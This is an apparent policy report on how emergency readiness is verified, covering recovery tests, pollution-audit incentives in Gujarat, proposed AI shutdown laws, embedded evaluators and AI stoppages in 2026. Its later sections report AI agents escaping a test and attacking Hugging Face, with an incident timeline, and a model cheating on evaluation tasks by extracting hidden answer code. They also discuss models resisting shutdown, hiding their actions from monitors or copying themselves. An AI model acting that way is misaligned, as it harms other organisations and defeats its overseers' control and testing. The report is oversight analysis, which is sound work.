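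In both cases the auditor may watch a recovery test but can often rely on the firm's record of it. Records are especially weak evidence about a control like Facebook's audit tool. An auditor could have confirmed that the tool existed, that a policy required it and that a sample of commands had passed through it. If the tool had processed all 25 commands in a sample, the zero-failure formula would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 11% of commands bypassed it. The sample would not show whether the tool could recognise a dangerous command, because all 25 might have been harmless. To test that, someone would have to give the tool a command it should block.

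### Rules for banks and exchanges

Financial regulators have gone beyond voluntary audits, partly because so many firms depend on the same suppliers. On 20 October 2026 a power failure at one Google Cloud site in London affected 38 services. CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026) reports that the failure disrupted the Revolut and Lloyds banking apps, and that Revolut's customers had trouble with payments across Europe. A bank can test its own recovery plan thoroughly and still know little about its cloud provider's site.

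The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Britain's rules use *impact tolerances*, the greatest disruption to an important service that a firm considers tolerable. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show they could stay within these limits. Regulation SCI, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2014, covers stock exchanges, clearing houses and some other parts of the securities markets.

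| | DORA | UK rules | Regulation SCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery target | Most firms set their own | Firms set their own | Two hours for critical systems, next business day for trading |
| Required tests | Recovery plans yearly; for selected firms, a simulated attack every three years | Regular tests of severe but plausible scenarios | Recovery test yearly |
| Who takes part | Independent testers, who may be employees; authorities oversee the simulated attacks | The firm decides | The exchange and the member firms it designates |
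| What the regulator gets | Summary of each simulated attack and a repair plan | Self-assessment on request | Report of a yearly review of systems |

Under the UK rules, firms must assume that a disruption has already happened and work out how they would cope. A bank therefore cannot dismiss a long blackout as too unlikely to consider, as Japan's nuclear regulators did. But the bank chooses which service to test, the longest outage it will tolerate and much of the scenario. A bank that needs 30 hours to restore payments would pass if it had set a tolerance of 48 hours and fail if it had set one of 24.

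Regulation SCI sets firmer targets and involves outsiders who have an interest in the result. A broker who must connect to an exchange's backup site will notice if the connection fails. The exchange still runs the test, and the industry usually holds its joint exercise on a Saturday, when markets are closed. This timing protects investors but leaves out the load of a trading day, the kind of condition that was also missing from Microsoft's laboratory.

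DORA's simulated attacks come closest to an independent, unannounced test. The testers attack live systems, only a few people at the firm know in advance, and the authority follows the work and certifies that it met the requirements. But the testers look for weaknesses that an intruder could use, and neither Facebook's faulty command nor Microsoft's overload involved an intruder. For ordinary recovery tests, DORA lets a firm's own staff do the testing if they are sufficiently independent, and most firms don't have to send the results to the regulator unless it asks.

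DORA also lets European supervisors oversee cloud companies that many financial firms rely on. In November 2025 they designated the first such companies, including Google Cloud and Microsoft. The supervisors can demand information from these companies and inspect them, whereas a single bank may be too small a customer to insist on either.

All three systems also require firms to report serious incidents, and DORA and Regulation SCI set deadlines in hours for the first reports. After a failure, a regulator could therefore check whether the firm's last test had included the part that broke. The public cannot do this, because none of the three requires a firm to publish its test results.

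### Who chooses the fault

Frequent live tests are stronger evidence of readiness than most of the checks in other industries. A black-start unit may be tested only once in three years on whether it can start without outside power, while a firm that practises chaos engineering can test a live service every day. Frequent testing also reveals when a change has broken something that passed an earlier test. Facebook restarted its services carefully after its 2021 outage, and Netflix had little disruption during the Amazon Web Services outage of 2015. Both cases suggest that practice helps in real emergencies.

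These tests give strong evidence only about the faults that engineers choose to inject, and engineers have reasons to avoid the worst ones. A firm can safely test the loss of a server or a region repeatedly because it has already designed for it. It is less likely to switch off the network it would need to end the test, or to overload every gateway during heavy traffic. Firms are also freer to publicise a drill that worked than one that failed, so the published record may be too favourable.

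An outside verifier could correct some of this without running the tests itself. The firm would provide a complete list of the systems its recovery depends on, including remote access, internal tools and suppliers, and the date it last disabled each one. The verifier would then choose several faults the firm had never tried and watch the firm test them, on live systems where that was safe and otherwise on a realistic copy. In 2021, such a list would have shown that Facebook had never tested the loss of its backbone.

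## What makes a readiness check trustworthy

An outside verifier who chose the faults for a technology firm's recovery test would make the test harder, but someone would still have to report the result honestly. A check can fail in either way. The test may be too easy to expose a weakness, or the person grading it may overlook the weakness or leave it out. The seven practices compare as follows:

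| | Black-start tests | US nuclear exercises | Japan's nuclear drills before 2011 | IAEA peer review | Emergency alert tests | Aircraft evacuation | Technology firms' recovery tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function tested | Starting a unit without the grid | Decisions and warnings in a radiation emergency | Response to a limited accident | A country's plans and organisation | Relaying a national message | Emptying a full cabin in 90 seconds | Keeping or restoring a service |
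| Share of the real system | One unit, up to the first conductor | Staff and emergency centres, with most repairs simulated | Officials and forecasts, few residents | Almost none | Most stations, but not listeners | One cabin and half its exits, or a calculation | Live servers, sometimes a whole region |
| Who watches | No outsider required | NRC and FEMA | The government, which ran them | Foreign specialists | Stations report on themselves | Aviation authorities | Mostly the firm's own staff |
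| Who pays | The companies involved | Plant owners, partly through fees | The government | Agreed with the host government | FEMA and the stations | The manufacturer | The firm |
| Known beforehand | Date and task | Date, but not the scenario | A familiar scenario | Dates and scope | Date and message | Date, but not which exits open | Whatever the firm decides |
| Interval | Three years | Two years | One year | On request | About three years | Once for each new type | From daily to yearly |
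| After a failure | Operator records it | Correction and retest, possibly shutdown | No fixed consequence | Recommendations and a follow-up | No pass mark | Fewer seats or a new test | The firm decides |
| Published | No | Yes | Very little | Yes, unless the government objects | Mostly totals | Sometimes | If the firm chooses |

### Faults of the test and faults of the tester

Some weaknesses are in the test itself, and even a scrupulous observer would record a pass despite them. The test may take place in easy conditions, as black-start tests do in mild weather. It may leave out an important part of the system, as Facebook's drills left out the network between its data centres. Or it may use unrepresentative people, as aircraft evacuation tests do when they exclude the frail.

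Other weaknesses lie with the tester. Japan's nuclear regulator depended on the power companies for expertise and let them miss deadlines. The IAEA reviewers who visited it in 2007 had the expertise but could not compel anyone to act, and they addressed the most important gap with only a mild suggestion. American broadcasters grade their own alert tests.

A test can be weak because its graders are not independent or because it is too easy to prepare for, and correcting one fault does little to correct the other. Nuclear exercises in the United States have the most independent graders of the seven practices, but everyone knows the date in advance. Technology firms run the most frequent live tests, but mostly judge the results themselves. This may be because an outside grader needs an appointment, agreed rules and a scenario that is fair to everyone, all of which make a test more predictable.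 Seven cases are too few to establish this as a rule, but anyone who adds an outside grader to a test should check that the test has not become easier as a result.

### Reading a pass rate

Suppose that 95% of sites pass a test. Most of them may be ready, the test may be easy, or the grader may be lenient. Let *u* be the share of sites that are not ready, *C* the test coverage, and *g* the chance that the grader records a failure that the test has revealed. If every site that is ready passes, then

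share of sites that fail = *u* × *C* × *g*.

With a perfect test and a perfect grader, a 5% failure rate means that 5% of sites are not ready. But the failure rate is also 5% if half the sites are not ready and either the test reveals only a tenth of their faults (0.5 × 0.1 × 1) or the test reveals every fault and the grader records only a tenth of them (0.5 × 1 × 0.1). We cannot distinguish these cases by testing more sites in the same way.

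To estimate *g*, someone else has to regrade a random sample without warning the original grader. To estimate *C*, the verifier can plant a known fault or run a harder version of the test at randomly chosen sites. The verifier can estimate *u* more directly from real emergencies.

Detailed scores also make a check more trustworthy, because they reveal when many results fall just inside the limit. Graders may be adjusting those results, or operators may be doing only as much as the rule requires. Repeating some of the measurements would show which. Comparing results over time requires the same test each year, and the American alert tests did not meet this condition.

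### The field experiment in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on graders comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured its water and air pollution, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board could close a plant or strike off a dishonest auditor. In a teaching case by HKS Case Program (2016), a board official recalled that he and his colleagues had suspected some auditors but "had no proof".

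Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the board in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They listed 633 small and medium-sized plants around Gujarat's two largest cities and randomly assigned half to the new system. After they removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, 233 plants remained in the new system and 240 under the old one, most of them textile factories.

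Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random and paid the auditors a fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Plants under the old system reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings. Staff from engineering colleges also repeated a random 20% of the new system's readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this might happen but not when. In the second year, their pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

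Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The board did not see the results. Auditors had reported violations of the legal limit on *particulates*, the fine solid matter in smoke, at 7% of these plants. The colleges found violations at 59%, which puts *g* at roughly 0.12. This is an approximation, because the two sets of readings came from different days. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

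Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new system reduced that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so they knew how to measure it under the old one too.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect is partly due to a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings,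 the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had evidence that those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the board.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with re-checks. If nobody re-checks, an auditor on a fixed fee can take a bribe or skip the work. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it had its own effect, but it began for every plant in the new system at once, so there was no random comparison.

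Gujarat approved random assignment, fixed fees and expert re-checks in 2012 and put them into force in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which funded the study.

### More inspections and new inspectors

Checking more often did much less than changing the auditors' incentives. In a parallel experiment, the team roughly doubled the board's own inspections at randomly chosen plants. In an earlier report to the funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that citations rose from 0.15 to 0.35 per plant, while the costliest penalties did not increase significantly. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that compliance improved only slightly, and estimated that inspections targeted by the board reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned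 at random. A verifier therefore needs random re-checks to estimate fairly how accurate the graders are, and should have an expert aim any extra tests at suspected weaknesses, where they find more.

Replacing the checker regularly is a common safeguard against familiarity, but a new firm chosen by the plant it audits also wants to be hired again. Gujarat's old system barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and its audit reports were still unreliable.

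Inspectors who are new to a site can notice more than those who have been there before. Jin and Lee (2018) studied restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010. After allowing for differences in strictness, they found that an inspector new to a restaurant reported 13 to 18% more violations than a returning one. They ruled out capture as the cause and attributed the difference to inspectors paying closer attention on a first visit and restaurants learning what a particular inspector cared about. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2015), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers' factories and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Teams with less training also reported fewer violations.

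The evidence for rotation is weaker in financial accounting. Researchers quoted by CPA Practice Advisor (2020) found "only limited evidence of fresh-look benefits" when American firms had to replace the partner leading an audit. One likely reason is that the incoming partner shadows the outgoing one and may inherit the same assumptions. Rotation is probably most useful where inspectors examine a physical site for themselves.

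### How far Gujarat applies to emergencies

J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* suggests that adapted versions of the reforms would produce similar results in other audit markets, but the researchers' own article warns that the findings may not apply to other sectors.

The finding about conflicts of interest probably applies to emergency readiness too, because an operator that chooses and pays its auditor has the same hold over a readiness report as over one on smoke. Emergency functions are harder to re-check, however. A factory pollutes every working day, so a college can measure it again ten days later, but a full evacuation is harder to repeat. A verifier can still repeat parts of a test, for example by starting the same generator without notice, telephoning the night shift or recording what a radio station broadcasts.

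The experiment also made auditors more honest without making the test more revealing. Both systems used the same pollution limit and instruments, and plants in both knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their filters properly that day. Conditions during the test could therefore differ from the conditions that mattered. This is a loophole in factory audits, but it is the main difficulty in testing an emergency system, because emergency conditions are absent on almost every day when anyone could test.

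Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms at work in the first year of the experiment. With only three qualified firms, assignment could still be random, but each operator would soon know all of them, and each firm might hope for other work from the operators it audits.

Proposals for auditing AI companies must also deal with the risk that an auditor loses income by reporting a failure. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours having a regulator choose the auditor, or a central fund pay it. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) expects publicly appointed private auditors to have fewer conflicts of interest, but it warns of delays and poorer access to sensitive evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct shares in the company they audit, and notes that other fields treat an auditor as dependent on a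 client that provides 10 or 15% of its yearly fees. Capping the share of fees that comes from one client limits what an auditor can lose by reporting a failure, but random assignment with fixed pay comes closer to removing that loss.

Public money does not guarantee independence either. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that permits are the largest source of income for several Indian pollution boards, which gives the boards a reason to keep issuing permits.

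Finally, the plants in Gujarat responded because the board punished violations. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of them at least once. Truthful reports would have had much less effect if the board had mainly filed bad results away, as happens with many black-start tests.

### Conditions for a sound check

None of the seven practices meets all of these conditions:

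1. The operator states the function, the time limit and the pass mark before the test. The 2011 alert test had no pass mark.
2. The test covers the connections between parts, in the order that crews would use them in an emergency. Crews in South Australia had tested their black-start unit in a different order.
3. The test includes the conditions that the emergency would bring, or the verifier states which ones are missing. Japan's drills and Microsoft's load tests both left out conditions that later mattered.
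4. Someone other than the operator chooses the fault, the moment or the people. Aircraft tests do this well by keeping the choice of exits secret. Facebook chose its own drills and never tried losing its backbone.
5. The operator neither chooses the grader nor sets the grader's pay, and a second expert re-checks a random share of the grades. In Gujarat this package removed about four-fifths of the false reports.
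6. The grader knows enough to contradict the operator and can impose a cost if the operator fails. Japan's regulator fell short on both counts, while the FAA can approve an aircraft for fewer passengers.
7. The first attempt counts in the record even if a second one succeeds. After the Limerick nuclear exercise, FEMA took mistakes off its list of open problems once organisations had repeated the tasks.
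8. The operator tests again after any important change, and claims no more reliability than the number of comparable tests supports. American grid companies can wait up to five years to verify a changed restoration plan.
9. The verifier publishes results for each site, including sites that did not report, so that others can compare them with what happens in a real emergency. The national totals from the alert tests do not allow this.

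## Laws and bills on checking AI shutdown capability

Politicians call a developer's ability to shut down its AI models a "kill switch". But a large developer may run copies of a model in many data centres, some owned by other companies, so stopping every copy requires a procedure that several organisations can carry out together.

Since 2024, American legislators have proposed several ways to make AI developers build a shutdown capability. They have paid less attention to how to check, before an emergency, that it works.

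### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown", according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. It defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model's training and the operation of every copy and modified version the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to describe when they would order a shutdown and consider whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill did not define "promptly" in minutes or hours.

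The limit to copies under the developer's control mattered because some companies publish a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Critics feared that the bill would "squash the open-source AI community", according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face, which hosts published models, publicly opposed it. eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* reports complaints about "technically infeasible requirements".

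The limit made the shutdown duty feasible for developers that publish weights, but it meant a shutdown would achieve less. If a developer ran 1,000 copies of a model and other people ran 10,000, the developer could have met the definition by shutting down only its own copies, while the other 10,000 kept running.

From 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. The developer would have published a redacted version of the auditor's report and given the state's attorney general the full version on request. But the auditor would not have had to watch a shutdown, and could have relied on a written procedure and the developer's own test records. The developer would also have chosen and paid the auditor, the same arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat.

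Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how they were used. In passages quoted by The Verge Today's *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom*, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security".

Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose 2025 report did not mention a kill switch, according to eWeek. SB 53, which he signed that year, does not require companies to build one either. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and it lets the attorney general seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply (Governor of California, 2025). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new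 AI safety plans* (2026) describes SB 53 as a compromise that replaced control with transparency, and notes that Illinois and New York have similar laws. The Illinois law, SB 315, adds yearly audits from 2028. These audits can show whether a company follows its own framework, but they will test a shutdown only if the auditors' standard requires it.

### The federal AI Kill Switch Act

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on AI shutdown. The public had just learned that AI agents from OpenAI (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own) had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*.

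As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. It would cover only companies that operate such a system, offer it to others, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. This could include a company that builds its products on another developer's model. The Department of Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions every year.

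Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to issue a rule requiring companies to maintain the technical capability to:

- stop *inference*, which is the running of a trained model to produce answers or actions;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut down the system.

The text does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. Unlike SB 1047, it does not mention stopping training. A company could cut off every customer while its own staff kept running the model, so a clear definition would have to cover internal use too.

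The department would have to renew the rule every year, but the bill does not require companies to demonstrate the capability even once. The department would also publish voluntary standards for shutting down a system, up to three months after the rule was due. Officials might add a compulsory test when they wrote the rule. They could also use the bill's investigative powers to demand documents and testimony before an emergency. A company that lacked the capability could be fined up to $2 million a day, but without a drill the department might not discover that the capability was missing.

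Besides a full shutdown, the department would have to consider milder measures, such as having a company slow a system down, disable one dangerous capability, or move customers to an earlier version. These options would make a shutdown less disruptive, but each is a separate function that can fail. A successful test of slowing a model down would be little evidence that the company could stop it.

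### Orders, audits and excuses

The department could order a company to act after deciding that a *covered incident* had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
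- loss of control, which includes a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The exclusion is reasonable for experiments in which researchers provoke a model to see what it will do. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal evaluation, so OpenAI could argue that the attack happened during structured testing. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. The bill does not settle the question. It is also unclear whether the bill covers unreleased models, which included one of those involved in the attack, since it concerns technology that a company makes available to others.

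A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating data, tell users where practicable, and confirm to the department that it had complied. The bill's deadline is "as soon as practicable", with no limit in minutes or hours.

The department would then check compliance by audit, remote data, on-site inspection or other forensic review. This is the bill's strongest verification clause, because the department would not have to rely on the company's word alone. But it applies only after the company confirms that it carried out the order. The bill sets no deadline for the check, and the department's required report to Congress need not include the result. Information that companies submit would also be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders might never learn whether the first attempt had worked.

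A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Another clause could weaken that penalty, because it excuses any violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a software fault kept a model running for 29 days after an order, the maximum penalty would be $580 million, but the company could argue that it owed nothing.

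Such an allowance makes sense for faults found in a drill because it encourages companies to look for them, but it makes much less sense for a fault that first appears in an emergency. Congress could keep this incentive by limiting the clause to faults that a company finds and reports before it receives an order.

FindLaw doubts that the AI Kill Switch Act will pass both chambers, and that anyone could shut down an uncontrollable system that had already escaped. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) describes two related bills that followed in September 2026. Tom Kean Jr, a Republican congressman, introduced the AI Emergency Button Act to keep people in control of complex AI systems. The bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, develop standards for controlling AI agents. Auditors could test AI agents against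 such standards, which the AI Kill Switch Act leaves to voluntary guidance.

### California returns to the kill switch

Newsom revived the idea of a kill switch two years after his veto. In September 2026 he signed two laws on who may check AI systems. SB 813 creates a framework for certifying independent verification organizations, private bodies that assess AI systems for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity. Neither law requires developers to build a shutdown mechanism.

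On 18 September the Governor of California signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which gave state officials until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. They had to consider whether each change was feasible and likely to work. One proposed change was a kill switch for frontier models, the most capable models of their time, with its effectiveness "verified on an ongoing basis" by an independent verification organization. The officials also had to consider placing these organizations inside laboratories, having them check companies' safety documents, and making companies report more kinds of incident.

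Continuous verification is much stronger than an audit after a shutdown, because developers often change their models, software and suppliers. But its value depends on the test, since "ongoing" could mean a daily automatic check of one component or a yearly meeting about paperwork.

The officials delivered their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on time, and Newsom released it on 18 November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would have to demonstrate that they could shut down their models in an emergency. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) adds that they would need "verified risk-containment protocols".

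According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, developers would prepare the protocols with their cloud providers. The protocols would cover stopping training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent technical bodies would test them periodically, partly to make sure that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Involving cloud providers is an important improvement, because a developer may not control the machines its models run on. Models already running on independent servers would still be hard to disable, the newspaper acknowledges.

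The developer would act first, and the state could order an immediate shutdown if the developer could not or would not contain the danger. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, describes the trigger as compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. California could act before harm occurred, whereas the federal bill requires a finding that an incident has occurred. The difference is smaller for a loss of control, which the federal bill counts as an incident even if nobody has been hurt.

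After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate, identify lessons and update its guidance. Companies would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours.

The recommendations are not binding. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

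| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | AI Kill Switch Act (introduced 2026) | California recommendations (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a company must be able to do | Stop training and every copy it controls | Stop inference, end access and shut down | Contain and shut down models, with cloud providers' help |
| Who checks | An auditor hired by the developer | Department of Homeland Security | Licensed verification organizations |
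| When | Yearly | After a company says it has obeyed an order | Periodically, before any emergency |
| By what test | An audit, with no shutdown required | Audit, remote data or inspection | A demonstration and tests of the protocols |
| Time limit for shutdown | "Promptly" | "As soon as practicable" | Not yet in law |
| What may follow failure | Civil action by the attorney general | Fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | A state shutdown order |

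California's recommendations come closest to a check that could find a fault before an emergency. The legislation will still need to specify how much of a developer's system a test must shut down, and how quickly.

In Britain, a proposed amendment would require data centres to have shutdown equipment and hold regular drills. These drills would test the physical part of a shutdown, which American proposals mostly leave to developers. But an operator can cut power to a hall of processors without knowing which models are running there, so a drill could show that the hardware stops without showing that a developer can find every copy of a dangerous model.

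The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord with President Donald Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord may give auditors access they would not otherwise have, but it is not legally enforceable.

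### Who could act as verifier

California does not yet have certified organizations to do this work. Newsom's order gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the application requirements and criteria under SB 813, and until 1 December 2027 to prepare the registry of auditors. Even if legislators required shutdown tests in December 2026, developers would have to wait for state-certified verifiers or use uncertified ones.

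A few non-profit groups and companies already evaluate frontier models, and some have begun to work inside laboratories as *embedded evaluators*. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two safety non-profits, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine how it monitors its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the repairs.

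OpenAI received the evaluators' full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. Some secrecy is reasonable, since describing a flaw in a shutdown system could help an attacker, and AI companies fear that evaluators might pass trade secrets to rivals. The California recommendations would still require verifiers to give the state unredacted findings, which would protect secrets without letting the company decide what its regulator learns.

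On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for on-site access, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Depending on the evaluation, the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, their tasks include looking for signs that models could secretly work against their developers and examining how OpenAI monitors its largest training run of one type. None of these tasks tests whether OpenAI could stop its models.

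Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and considers the partners credible, but argues that the agreements do not fulfil a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. That access would matter for a shutdown test, because a verifier who sees only the systems that OpenAI selects could confirm that those systems stop, but could not tell whether the company had left others out.

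Evaluators also depend on the laboratories' goodwill. METR (2026) disclosed that it had evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the summary METR published. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the work continues.

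California's advisers suggest that the state consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting companies hire their auditors. The state could revoke the licence of a verifier that lacked independence or expertise. As in Gujarat, it would also need to control fees and re-check some results. The advisers also propose a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, to fund a public computing service. If a smaller audit reduces the surcharge, companies have another reason to buy less auditing. A fixed levy on developers would avoid this problem.

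Qualified verifiers may be as scarce as independent ones. The existing evaluators mostly study how models behave, while a shutdown test requires someone who understands cloud accounts, networks and data-centre controls. A verification team would probably need both kinds of specialist, because the model itself may affect the test. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated with the same method. In one task the model extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. Cheating on a software task is different from resisting shutdown, but a capable model, unlike a diesel generator, might recognise that it is being tested. A verifier would therefore have reason to run some shutdown tests without giving the model any sign of them beforehand.

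### Cost, security and abuse of power

The cost of building a shutdown mechanism is separate from the cost of using it. A developer already needs tools to withdraw a faulty model, and the federal bill applies only to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. Using the mechanism could cost customers far more, and McEachran warns organisations to prepare for disruption to their daily operations. The federal bill partly addresses this by requiring officials to consider backup systems and the risk to critical infrastructure.

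Supporters also argue that developers will benefit. Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, said in a statement published by Rep. Lieu's office that "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", arguing that customers will trust systems that their makers can control. That may be true of hospitals or banks that insist on evidence of safety, but developers would have much less reason to pay for a drill if customers could not see the results.

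A shutdown mechanism could itself be dangerous, because an intruder who gained control of it could deliberately cause the kind of outage that Facebook's staff caused by mistake in 2021. Requiring two people to approve each command or using a separate control network would reduce this risk. But such protections can also delay a legitimate shutdown, just as locked buildings slowed Facebook's recovery. A verifier would therefore have to test that an unauthorised person could not trigger the mechanism and measure how long an authorised person took to complete a shutdown.

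Under the federal bill, the government would send a shutdown order and the company would carry it out. This avoids creating a government system that an attacker could use to stop several companies' models at once. A company must still be able to recognise a genuine order, so drills should include a forged one.

A harder objection to answer is that a government might abuse shutdown orders to punish a company it disliked or silence a service that criticised it. Under the federal bill, the same department would decide that an incident had occurred, issue the order and hear the first appeal. It would have to consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but this would not suspend the order, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five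 days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court.

The bill requires a "proportionate" response and a report to Congress, but its definition of losing control is broad, since software often does things its makers did not intend, and it has no rule for when an order ends. The danger of abuse would remain even without a shutdown law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls on two Anthropic models, and the company suspended access for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality.

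California's recommendations contain stronger limits. Officials would need compelling evidence, and would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. The court might then mistakenly allow a dangerous model to restart. Earlier shutdown tests could help a judge decide, because a developer that had shown it could stop the model quickly would have a better case for running it during the appeal.

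## What the AI stoppages of 2026 showed

No American law yet requires AI developers to demonstrate a shutdown, but developers stopped several systems in 2026. OpenAI halted tests after its agents attacked another company, Anthropic withdrew two models after a government order, and both companies paused some of their training. These were not planned tests, so nobody had set a time limit or a pass mark. The records still give some idea of how long each company took to notice a problem, decide what to do and act.

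### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. Agents running on these models broke into Hugging Face. Most of the clock times below come from OpenAI's incident report.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since first breach |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents first obtain internal data from Hugging Face | – |
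| 13 July, 00:54 | Last logged action against Hugging Face | 1 day 20 hours |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | 5 days |
| 19 July, 12:03 | An OpenAI monitoring tool raises an alert | 8 days 7 hours |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests | 8 days 13 hours |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | 9 days |
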